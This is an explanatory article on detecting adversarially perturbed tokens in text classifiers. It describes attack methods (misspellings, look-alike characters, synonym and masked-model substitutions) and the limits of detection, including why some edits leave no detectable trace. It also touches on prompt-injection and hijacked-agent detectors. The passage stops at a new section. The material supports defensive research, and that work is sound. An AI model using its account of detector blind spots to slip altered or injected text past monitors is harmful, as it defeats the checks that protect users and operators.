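# Token-level perturbation detection as a defence for language models, and how well it carries over to unseen attacks

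## What a token-level detector does and what it is meant to catch

Token-level perturbation detection defends a language model against text that someone has altered to change the model's output. A detector checks the text before it reaches the model and marks each token as altered or clean. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, either a whole word or a piece of one, called a subword. The model under attack is called the victim model. In most of the experiments, it is a classifier, which sorts texts into a few classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews.

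The attacker starts from a text X that the classifier F labels correctly and looks for an altered version X′ such that F(X′) ≠ F(X), while the similarity in meaning between X and X′ stays above some minimum. A person should still assign both versions to the same class. Many attacks need no access to the classifier's internals. The attacker submits texts to the classifier, measures how far the probability of the correct class falls when a given word is removed, and edits the most influential words first.

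Changing a small share of the words in a text can make a language model misclassify it. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers built on BERT, the language model that Google released in 2018 and that much of this research targets. Changing 6.1% of the words in IMDB film reviews cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. Short news items needed more changes, 22% of the words, to cut accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. More recently, in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) still put the success rate of such attacks at often above 90% against strong transformers, the network design behind BERT and its successors.

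Attacks can also target models other than classifiers. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an English-to-German translation system. When the attacker changed "100°F" to "102°F" in a complaint about the heat, the German output gave the temperature as 22°C.

### Attack families

Attacks differ in their search methods and constraints, but the kind of edit matters most for detection because the edit is what remains in the text. Attacks that make the same kind of edit form a family.

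DeepWordBug, a character-level attack introduced by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters, so that "Artist" becomes "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst". The word-based models of the time looked up each word in a fixed dictionary. They treated a misspelt word, which had no entry, as "unknown" and gave it a numerical representation far from that of the original. Models that use subwords are vulnerable because they split a misspelt word into more, or rarer, pieces than the correct spelling, an effect called fragmentation.

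TextBugger (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) belongs mostly to this family, but it also uses look-alike characters and synonyms. It can turn "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish" or "fooilsh", but also into "fo0lish", with a zero for a letter, or into "silly". For each word, it keeps whichever version lowers the victim model's confidence most. A detector trained on TextBugger has therefore already met some look-alike characters and some synonyms, so those families are not entirely new to it even when an experiment presents one of them as unseen.

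**Look-alike characters.** *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduced VIPER, which replaces characters with visually similar Unicode characters, such as a plain "c" with an accented one. Even when VIPER altered characters with a probability of 80%, annotators recovered at least 93% of the original characters on average, whereas the performance of the language systems tested dropped by up to 82%. VIPER picks characters at random and doesn't search for influential words, so it is as likely to alter a character in "the" as one in "terrible".

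Some attacks replace words with substitutes taken from synonym lists or embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, uses embeddings that other researchers had tuned to bring synonyms closer together, and keeps only substitutes with the same part of speech as the original word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, which takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and replaces names with other names of the same type. In one of the paper's examples, changing "nuclear" to "atomic" in a headline about South Korea changes its classification from science and technology to world news.

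A spelling checker cannot catch "atomic" because it is a correctly spelled word. But synonyms often fit badly in context. As Roth and colleagues observe, a synonym list usually does not show which sense of a word the text uses, and an embedding has the same limitation because it represents all of a word's senses as a single point.

Some attacks choose substitute words with a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanked-out words from the words around them. Two of these attacks use BERT, a masked language model, against classifiers, including classifiers built on BERT itself. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) blanks out a word and has BERT propose replacements. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word in place while BERT proposes replacements, which keeps them closer to the original meaning.

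BAE's replacements are more fluent than TextFooler's. From the original "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises" and BAE "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". When Garg and Ramakrishnan asked annotators to rate naturalness from 1 to 5, the originals scored 4.26 on one dataset, BAE's replacements 3.91 and TextFooler's 3.17. BERT-Attack also makes fewer edits. On Yelp restaurant reviews it changed 4.1% of the words, compared with 12.8% for TextFooler, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 5.1%. Attacks like BAE and BERT-Attack look like the hardest family for a token-level detector, because there are fewer altered tokens to find and they come from the same sort of model that many detectors use to judge whether a word fits its context.

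### One sentence through the pipeline

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) presents an early detector called DISP and illustrates the edits with a line of praise from a film review, "Old-form moviemaking at its best." Adding a letter turns "best" into "beast", removing one gives "bet", and swapping the last two gives "bets". The two word-level attacks replace "best" with "way" or "aggrandize". All three character edits happen to produce real English words, so a checker that looks up one word at a time would miss them, and they can be detected only from context.

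The detector reads the whole altered line and gives every token a score, for example an estimated probability that someone has changed it. It flags each token that scores above a chosen threshold. If the detector works, "beast" scores high and the other words low.

What the system does after detection depends on its purpose. One option is to reject the text. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue for this when a company analyses reviews to learn what its customers think, because an attacker's review is of no use for that even if the classifier labels it correctly. A second option is to mask the flagged token by replacing it with a blank marker. In this example, masking removes "beast" but leaves the sentence without the word that carried the praise. The third option is to repair the token by replacing it with an estimate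 of the original, as when DISP turned "bet" back into "best".

To learn the task, a detector usually needs examples with a label for each token. Whoever generates the attacks has both versions of every text, so a program can make the labels by lining up the two and comparing them:

| Clean text | Old-form | moviemaking | at | its | best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | Old-form | moviemaking | at | its | beast |
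| Label (1 = perturbed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Labelling the perturbed words is trivial when an attack only replaces one word with another, because a program can compare the two texts position by position. But BAE can also add words. One of its outputs begins "This lovely film platform offers", where the original has "This film offers". A comparison by position would find a mismatch at every word after the first and label nearly the whole sentence as perturbed. The program instead has to find the smallest set of edits that turns the original into the altered text, which here marks only "lovely" and "platform". If the victim model or the detector splits an altered word into subwords, each one needs the word's label. A space inserted into a word, as in "f oolish", turns one clean word into two perturbed ones, and a deleted word leaves no token to label.

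Even with perfect alignment, a label of 1 means only that the token differs from the original. That token may not have changed the victim model's answer, since an attack may edit several words before the predicted class flips.

### Token-level detection, input-level detection and retraining

A token-level detector gives a verdict or a score for every token, while an input-level detector gives one verdict for the whole text. The two are easy to confuse because some input-level detectors compute their verdict from token scores. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each token, masks the most suspicious ones and flags the text if the victim model's confidence shifts enough. Tuck and Verma's GPS detector also uses scores for individual words to reach a single verdict.

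A detector can classify a text correctly without having found the right tokens. Tuck and Verma checked this by comparing how well GPS ranked the altered words with how accurately it classified whole texts, across 24 combinations of dataset, victim model and scoring method for each attack. The rank correlation between the two was 0.66 for BERT-Attack. For DeepWordBug, which edits characters, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPS could recognise the DeepWordBug texts as attacked, but its success had little to do with locating the edits. Recognising an attack is enough to reject a text, but repairing the text requires localisation, which means knowing which tokens changed.

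Detectors of both kinds leave the victim model unchanged. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked texts to the victim's training data so that it learns to classify them correctly. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022), most work on defences takes this route. It requires access to the victim and retraining, and, as Yoo and colleagues note, it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on normal text. A separate detector can protect a model that its user reaches only through a web service, provided that the detector needs nothing from inside the victim. The best version of GPS does not meet this condition, because it uses the victim's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

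### How researchers measure detection

Suppose an attacker has altered 50 of the 1,000 tokens in a set of texts. A detector flags 60 tokens, 40 of which the attacker altered. The usual measures are then as follows.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged tokens that are perturbed | 40/60 = 67% |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of perturbed tokens that the detector flags | 40/50 = 80% |
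| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R) | 73% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean tokens that the detector flags | 20/950 = 2.1% |

The same formulas apply to an input-level detector, with whole texts in place of tokens. The same number means something very different for tokens than for whole texts, because a long review contains hundreds of tokens and each one could cause a false alarm.

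All four figures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more perturbed tokens and flags more clean ones. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold and taking the area under the curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A user has to pick one threshold, however, and a good AUC does not guarantee good results there. Many studies therefore also give the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Both Yoo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues fix the latter at 10% of clean inputs. (Yoo and colleagues define the true-positive rate in words as the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. That is precision. The quantity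 that belongs on the curve is the share of attacked inputs caught.)

In their benchmark, Yoo and colleagues count a text as adversarial only if the attack on it succeeded. Tuck and Verma also leave out failed attacks, so recall in these studies is the share of successful attacks that the detector catches. A deployed detector would also encounter failed attacks, and Yoo and colleagues concede that including them would make the test harder and perhaps more realistic.

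### What can change after training

A detector is trained, or at least has its threshold set, under particular conditions, and Tuck and Verma distinguish three ways those conditions can change. In attack shift, the detector faces an attack that its developers did not use. In dataset shift, the texts change, as when a detector trained on restaurant reviews has to judge film reviews. In model shift, the detector is paired with a different victim model, such as DeBERTa instead of RoBERTa, both successors of BERT.

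Attack shift can be small or large. TextFooler and BERT-Attack draw their substitute words from different sources, but a detector trained on the first and tested on the second still has to find a real word in the wrong place. If the detector is trained on DeepWordBug instead, whatever it has learned about odd strings of letters from that attack's misspellings may be useless against BERT-Attack's fluent substitutes. A result on "an unseen attack" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the experiment used for training and testing.

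Model shift can affect even a detector that doesn't use the victim model, because most attacks choose their edits by querying the victim. A different victim leads to different word changes, and therefore to different altered texts.

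## What can be calculated before any experiment

### False flags add up with length

Because a token-level detector judges every token, a small error rate per token can become a large one per text. Suppose that the detector wrongly flags each clean token with probability a, and that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. A clean text of n tokens then escapes without a false flag with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one false flag is

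1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on film-review sentences from SST-2, which average 19 tokens, and full film reviews from IMDb, which average 262. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean tokens, a 19-token sentence has a 17% chance of at least one false flag and a 262-token review has a 93% chance. To keep false alarms on 262-token reviews down to 5%, the detector could flag only about one clean token in 5,000.

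Errors in real text are not independent. A rare surname may split into four subwords that all look odd, and someone who spells badly usually does so throughout. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens in nine reviews out of ten and 9.1% in the tenth, which is full of slang and foreign names. The average is still 1%, but only about 31% of 262-token reviews contain a false flag, and the difficult reviews contain about 24 false flags each.

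Clustering can also cause more clean texts to be rejected. A rule that rejects only texts with at least six flags would reject 5% of clean 262-token reviews if errors were independent, but 10% with the clustered errors, because nearly all the difficult reviews would still reach six flags. The rule would also miss many attacks that change fewer than six words. RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, avoids the build-up of false flags by masking five tokens however long the text is and making a single decision per text.

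Length matters for repair too, because it affects what share of the flagged tokens are actually perturbed. Suppose an attacker has altered one token, the detector has an 80% chance of catching it, and a is again 1%. On average, about 82% of flags would be correct in a 19-token sentence, but only 23% in a 262-token review. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar drop with an ordinary spelling corrector that they ran for comparison. It caught about 94% of words with an inserted letter in both datasets, but 51% of its flags were correct on SST-2 and only 4% on IMDb.

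### When attacks are rare

On AG-News, a set of short news items, RTD-Guard catches 97.5% of successful TextFooler attacks at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of clean inputs. Whether an alarm is likely to be real also depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of inputs that are attacked, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

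For 100,000 inputs, the results are as follows.

| Inputs attacked | Attacked inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 48,750 | 5,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 975 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 9,990 | 1% |

Catching the remaining 2.5% of attacks would hardly change the bottom row. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real attacks.

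Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example was a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false. If a language-model defence repairs flagged texts automatically, nobody has to read the alarms, but false alarms cause it to alter clean texts.

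A detector's precision on one set of data does not carry over to another where genuine positives are rarer. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tests one detector on three pools of data. Its precision averaged 95.5% in the two pools where most items were genuine positives, but was only 18.3% in the third, where 10.5% were. Bayes' rule gives almost the same figure, 17.7%, from the 10.5% share, the detector's false-positive rate and its true-positive rate in that pool.

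Bayes' rule is exact, but error rates measured in a test may not hold in use, because the false-positive rate depends on which clean inputs the detector receives. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that read logs of an AI agent's tool use. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 11.7% of its alarms would be real if the harmless sessions were all ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all difficult.

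The share of attacked inputs is also a guess, and it probably varies over time. Most attacks query the victim model repeatedly, so a single attacker could produce a burst of altered texts after weeks without any.

### A limit on every detector

Some attacks may be hard to detect because the altered texts look too much like clean ones. Let P be the probability distribution of clean texts and Q that of attacked texts. With its threshold fixed, an input-level detector flags some set A of all possible texts. Its false-positive rate is the probability P(A) that a clean text falls in this set, and its true-positive rate is Q(A). The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the two probabilities that any set can produce. It follows that

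TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q).

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses this inequality to set a limit on detectors of machine-written text, but the proof works for any two distributions. The distance also equals 1 minus the overlap between the distributions, which makes it easy to calculate in a small invented example. Suppose that every text belongs to one of three kinds:

| Kind of text | Clean | Attacked | Overlap (the smaller share) |
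|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a misspelling | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| No misspelling, but a word that fits badly | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Neither | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The overlap is 40%, so the distance is 0.6. A detector that flags the top two kinds catches 80% of attacked texts and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones, a difference of 60 percentage points, which is the largest possible. Flagging only misspellings catches 60% and wrongly flags 10%, a difference of 50 points.

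A detector that uses more than these three kinds might separate the texts better. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a cruder score can lose separation between two sources but cannot add any. The distance between whole texts therefore sets the final limit, even for detectors that consult the victim model, because that model's output depends on the same text.

Nobody can calculate this distance for real language, but an experiment can give a lower bound. RTD-Guard's 97.5% detection rate at a 10% false positive rate implies a distance of at least 0.875, apart from sampling error, between clean news items and those that TextFooler successfully altered. The theoretical limit therefore allows accurate detection of that attack. A poor result is much weaker evidence that the distance is small, because the detector may be a bad one.

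The extreme case is an edit that turns one ordinary sentence into another. If clean reviews use "film" and "movie" equally often and in the same contexts, and an attacker swaps each for the other, the altered reviews have exactly the same distribution as the clean ones. The distance between the two distributions is zero, so every detector flags the same share of both. Swapping one plausible number for another can have the same effect.

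If an attacker keeps only the token swaps that fool the victim model, the victim misclassifies every attacked text but classifies most clean texts correctly. A detector can use this difference only if it recognises when the victim is wrong, which amounts to classifying the text better than the victim does.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a classifier that can reject suspicious inputs can be turned into one that never rejects and withstands changes half as large. For example, suppose the original classifier accepts and correctly labels a clean text, and either rejects or correctly labels every version with up to six changed words. The new classifier then withstands up to three changed words. When the original rejects one of these altered texts, the new classifier searches all texts within three word changes of it for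 one that the original accepts, and returns that text's label. The search always succeeds because the clean text is among the candidates. Any text it finds is at most six changes from the clean text, so the label is correct.

The search would take far too long to run. But Tramèr argues that claims of equally strong detection deserve the same suspicion as claims of robust classification, because robust classifiers have proved so hard to build. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he checked, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. His theorem concerns every possible edit within the allowed distance, so it doesn't cast doubt on a high detection rate against one particular attack, such as RTD-Guard's against TextFooler.

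The total variation limit does not require tokens or errors to be independent, but it treats clean text as a single distribution, although clean text comes from many different writers. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) works out the consequences for detectors of AI-written essays, and the same calculation applies here. Suppose a tenth of writers produce text at a distance of only 0.05 from attacked text, perhaps because they misspell many words. A detector that catches 80% of attacks must wrongly flag at least 75% of these writers' text. If everyone writes equally often, that alone is at least 7.5% of all clean text. If the operator caps the false-positive rate at 1% for every writer, the detector can catch at most 6% of attacks.

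Several texts from one sender give a detector more evidence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance grows with the number of independent samples. If single texts are at distance δ, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, or very roughly a hundred when δ is 0.1. An attacker who keeps querying the victim model may well send that many texts, but they will mostly be near-copies of one another, which makes them far from independent.

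### What a new attack changes

A detector must meet two further requirements to work on a new attack. The feature it scores must separate clean tokens from those the new attack altered, and the threshold chosen earlier must still divide the two groups well enough to be useful. A misspelling detector fails the first requirement when the attack uses synonyms. The old threshold can also fail when the feature still separates the tokens. The invented scores below show the difference between these two failures.

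| Token score | Clean tokens | Attack used to set the threshold | New attack with fainter traces | New attack with no traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 90% | 4% |
| Above 0.5 | 1% | 95% | 5% | 1% |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 1% of clean tokens, 95% of tokens altered by the attack its developers used, and only 5% of tokens altered by the attack with fainter traces. Tokens altered by the fainter attack still tend to score higher than clean ones, with an AUC of about 0.95 (counting scores in the same band as ties), compared with 0.99 for the original attack. This is a threshold failure, because lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch 95% of them. The attack with no traces causes a ranking failure. Altered and clean tokens have the same distribution of scores, so the AUC is 0.5 and no threshold can help.

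Reporting only the AUC of 0.95 would make the detector look almost unaffected by the fainter attack, while reporting only the 5% would make it look useless. Moving the threshold raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% of clean tokens. If errors are independent, 62% of clean 19-token sentences and practically all clean 262-token reviews would then contain a false flag. The developers also could not know how far to move the threshold without examples of the new attack, since clean text does not show where the altered tokens score.

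A very low score on a missed attack does not show which kind of failure occurred. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. On the attacks they missed, the detectors were on average at least 99% confident that the text was safe. A lower threshold would still catch these attacks if clean texts scored even lower.

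Attack shift alone cannot change the false-positive rate, because the clean text and the threshold stay the same. If a detector raises more false alarms in use than in testing, the clean text must have changed. *SpecGuard* (2026) gives an example from a detector of hidden triggers planted in language models. The detector's typical score on clean inputs differed between chat, mathematics, code and news summaries, but its average score on triggered inputs stayed well separated from all four. The remedy was therefore to reset the threshold using clean text from the setting where the detector would be used.

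Resetting the threshold is not always enough. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly on its standard test set, but it flagged about a third of a separate collection of harmless prompts, most of them about security. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the standard test and a false positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts. Many of the harmless prompts scored as high as real attacks. This ranking failure did not show up on the standard test because that test contained too few prompts of that kind.

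## Detectors trained on labelled perturbations

The most direct way to build a token-level detector is to train a model on attacked texts in which every altered token is labelled.

### How DISP scores a token

DISP, the detector by Zhou and colleagues, has a discriminator that finds altered tokens and a second part that replaces them. The discriminator first runs BERT on the whole text to turn each token into a vector of 768 numbers. The vector also depends on the surrounding words, so "beast" gets a different vector in "Old-form moviemaking at its beast" than in a sentence about a wild animal.

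A logistic classifier then computes two scores for each token from its vector T, one for the class "clean" (c = 0) and one for "perturbed" (c = 1):

y_c = w_c · T + b_c.

Training sets the weights w_c and the constants b_c. The discriminator flags a token when y₁ exceeds y₀. The two scores also give an estimated probability that the token is perturbed, p = exp(y₁) / (exp(y₀) + exp(y₁)), and y₁ exceeds y₀ exactly when p is above 0.5.

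Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a perturbed token and −log(1 − p) for a clean one, where p is the model's estimate of the probability that the token is perturbed. The loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. If "beast" is perturbed, the loss is 0.9 when p is 0.4 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

In each pass through the training data, Zhou and colleagues sampled attacked texts from both the character-level and word-level attacks illustrated earlier with "best". One of the two word-level attacks replaces the original word with a random word ("aggrandize"), and the other replaces it with one of its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding ("way").

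For the test, they made 50 altered versions of each text and kept one that changed the victim model's prediction. If none did, they kept the version that left the victim least confident. The test therefore includes failed attacks, which Yoo et al. and Tuck and Verma left out. On IMDb most of the attacks must have failed, because the undefended victim's accuracy fell only from 94% to 86%.

### Which edits DISP finds

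Zhou and colleagues compared DISP with a spelling corrector, counting each word the corrector changed as flagged. The table gives the F1 for perturbed tokens.

| Edit | DISP, SST-2 | Corrector, SST-2 | DISP, IMDb | Corrector, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted character | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Deleted character | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Swapped characters | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
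| Random word | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Embedding neighbour | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

DISP does best on misspellings, which usually leave a string that was rare in BERT's pretraining data. It does slightly worse on deletions than on insertions, perhaps because removing a letter more often leaves a real word, as when "best" becomes "bet". The spelling corrector, which probably has the same problem, caught 94% of the insertions on SST-2 but only 81% of the deletions.

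Embedding neighbours are much harder to detect because people use them in similar contexts to the words they replace. On SST-2, DISP detected 55% of them, and 48% of its flags were correct. Random words usually fit the sentence worse, so they are easier to detect.

DISP's results are worse on IMDb for every type of edit. This is partly because precision falls as texts get longer, as calculated earlier. But recall also fell, from 89% to 51% for inserted characters, and extra clean tokens cannot lower recall if the detector treats each token as before.

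A likely cause is that training on long texts made the detector require stronger evidence to flag a token. A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns how common perturbed tokens are as well as what they look like. If each training text contains one perturbed token, the evidence from a token and its context must favour "perturbed" by more than 18 to 1 in 19-token sentences, and by more than 261 to 1 in 262-token reviews, before p passes 0.5. DISP could therefore flag an odd-looking word in a short sentence but miss it in a long review.

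The error rates fit this explanation. If each test text also contains one perturbed token, DISP wrongly flagged about 0.14% of clean tokens on SST-2 and 0.02% on IMDb in the insertion test. It was less likely to flag both clean and perturbed tokens on IMDb, as it would be with a stricter threshold. A lower threshold on IMDb might recover some of the missed edits but produce more false flags. Zhou and colleagues give results for only one threshold. BERT's input limit may also have contributed, since it reads at most 512 tokens at a time and the longest IMDb review has 2,738.

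### False flags per perturbed token

Precision and recall can be combined to show how many clean tokens a detector wrongly flags for each token that an attacker has altered. If there are N perturbed tokens, the detector correctly flags recall × N of them. Dividing that number by the precision gives the total number of flags. Subtracting the correct flags and dividing by N leaves

false flags per perturbed token = recall × (1/precision − 1).

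For inserted characters on IMDb, the spelling corrector has a recall of 0.937 and a precision of 0.043, while DISP has a recall of 0.507 and a precision of 0.915. At these rates, for every 100 inserted characters, the corrector would find 94 and wrongly flag about 2,100 clean words. DISP would find 51 and wrongly flag about five.

| Edit | DISP, SST-2 | Corrector, SST-2 | DISP, IMDb | Corrector, IMDb |
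|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted character | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 21 |
| Deleted character | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 21 |
| Swapped characters | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 21 |
| Random word | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 21 |
| Embedding neighbour | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 21 |

The corrector's figures hardly change from one attack to the next, because it makes mistakes on the same names and unusual words in a review whichever word the attacker changes. DISP's figures on IMDb range from 0.05 to 0.81 across attacks, even though the clean words in a review stay almost the same. When words are replaced with embedding neighbours on IMDb, DISP flags about four clean tokens for each perturbed one it finds.

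One possible explanation is that a substituted word makes its neighbours look suspicious too, since BERT computes each token's vector from the whole context. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) includes an example consistent with this. In the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", the PWWS attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous". DISP replaced "impertinent" and the unaltered "a" before it, but left "odoriferous" in place. The victim model still returned to the correct label.

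Neighbouring words are unlikely to account for the whole difference, because DISP misses four fifths of the substitutions themselves on IMDb. Training a separate discriminator for each attack would also make the figures vary in this way, although the paper describes training on a mixture.

### Explaining an input-level detector instead

A detector can also locate edits without token labels in training. The developer trains it to tell attacked texts from clean ones, then identifies which words led to its classification. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021), in *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, compared this approach with a token classifier similar to DISP's. They used eleven attacks, including TextFooler, BAE, DeepWordBug and VIPER, against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The five datasets covered sentiment and abusive language.

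Xie and colleagues' token classifier is a logistic regression on BERT's vectors. It scores subwords, but they evaluated it on whole words, counting a word as flagged if any of its subwords was flagged. Words that split into more subwords therefore have more chances of being falsely flagged.

Xie and colleagues instead used the victim model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes a text. They trained an input-level detector on the mean and variance of these numbers in each layer, then applied LIME, a general method for explaining a classifier's decisions. LIME removes words from a text at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word an importance score. Their method ranks the words by this score and flags them from the top down, stopping at the first word whose score is a tenth or less of the previous one's.

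The token classifier reached a class-averaged F1 of 0.74 and the LIME method 0.63, compared with 0.53 for random guessing. Class-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 for perturbed words and the F1 for clean words. It is usually higher than the F1 for perturbed words alone because clean words are more common and easier to get right. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 tokens, the F1 is 0.73 for perturbed tokens and 0.98 for clean ones, so the class average is 0.86. Xie and colleagues' 0.74 is therefore a weaker result than DISP's 0.73 for random words on SST-2.

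The token classifier tends to flag whole regions, whereas the LIME method generally misses more perturbed words. When an attack changed "Vile and tacky" to "Hateful and dorky" in one review, the classifier flagged all three words, including the unchanged "and", while the LIME method flagged no clean word. When an attack changed "Wake up bitches" to "Following up fairies", the LIME method missed "fairies". Xie and colleagues explain that an input-level detector needs to recognise only one perturbed word to classify the text correctly, so the other perturbed words may have little influence on its output.

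Both methods did badly on a tweet containing user names and a link, and the token classifier did worse. It found one substituted word and missed every change to the names and the link. Some of those changes look like by-products of the attack software. The altered tweet has extra spaces inside the link and lower-case letters in place of capitals, changes an attacker would have little reason to make. If such changes are labelled as perturbations, a detector is penalised for ignoring harmless formatting.

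Accented letters caused a different problem, because BERT's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, removed the accents before the text reached the classifier. "îs" became "is", identical to the clean word, so the classifier could detect the change only from other traces in the sentence. This is harmless if the victim model uses the same tokenizer, because the accents don't reach it either. But RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps accents, so a detector built on BERT can miss a change that affects a RoBERTa victim.

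A model that reads individual characters avoids this problem. *BitAbuse* (2025) tests one, Character BERT, on restoring phishing messages written with look-alike characters. Character BERT used context to restore the altered words almost perfectly, whereas a spelling checker got much worse as the share of altered characters in a sentence rose.

### New datasets, familiar attacks

Both studies also tested their detectors on datasets not used in training. Zhou and colleagues trained DISP on IMDb and used it to protect a classifier of SST-2 sentences. After repair, the classifier's accuracy on attacked sentences averaged 80.1%, compared with 80.8% when DISP was trained on SST-2 and 63.5% with no defence. The largest loss for any one type of edit was 1.5 percentage points, for random words.

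This is a mild test, since both datasets consist of film reviews. It also measures the victim model's accuracy after repair, which could stay high even if the detector became worse at locating perturbed tokens. Moving from short texts to long ones might have been harder. If a detector trained on SST-2 kept wrongly flagging 0.14% of clean tokens, it would average about 0.4 false flags in a 262-token review, compared with 0.05 for one trained on IMDb.

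In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the token classifier's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.69 on new datasets, and the LIME method's fell from 0.63 to 0.28. A score of 0.28 is well below random guessing. Flagging no words would score higher unless most of the words were perturbed, so the method must have flagged many clean ones. The stopping rule may be the cause. If no particular words account for the input-level detector's verdict, the importance scores may be similar for all words, and the method then continues down the list without reaching a tenfold drop.

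The activations themselves also carry over badly to new datasets. Xie and colleagues used a victim model trained on each new dataset, so the activations changed along with the texts. Their other activation-based classifiers, such as one meant to distinguish character-level from word-level attacks, were only 50% to 55% accurate on new datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The token classifier probably lost so little because its BERT vectors come from a model that stays the same whatever the victim.

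Neither study measures how well its detector handles unseen attacks. DISP was trained and tested on the same five kinds of edit, and Xie and colleagues used the same collection of attacks for training and testing.

Mozes and colleagues came closer to testing DISP on unseen attacks. They used PWWS and a genetic attack, which searches for effective combinations of synonyms. Both differ from the edits in Zhou and colleagues' training data, but Mozes and colleagues don't say how they trained their copy of DISP. DISP caught 66% of the texts that PWWS had successfully altered on IMDb and 60% on SST-2, while wrongly flagging 9.4% and 11.9% of clean texts. A simpler detector based on word frequency caught 76% and 66% of the PWWS texts at similar false-positive rates.

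DISP's 66% on IMDb is measured over whole texts, while its 21% recall for embedding neighbours is measured over tokens, so the two figures can't be compared directly. PWWS often replaces several words in a text, and the detector can succeed on an input-level test even if it finds only some of them.

### Token classifiers for prompt injection

Recent token classifiers apply the same training method to prompt injection. The perturbed tokens make up the hidden instruction and form a continuous run, unlike the single altered words in DISP's tests.

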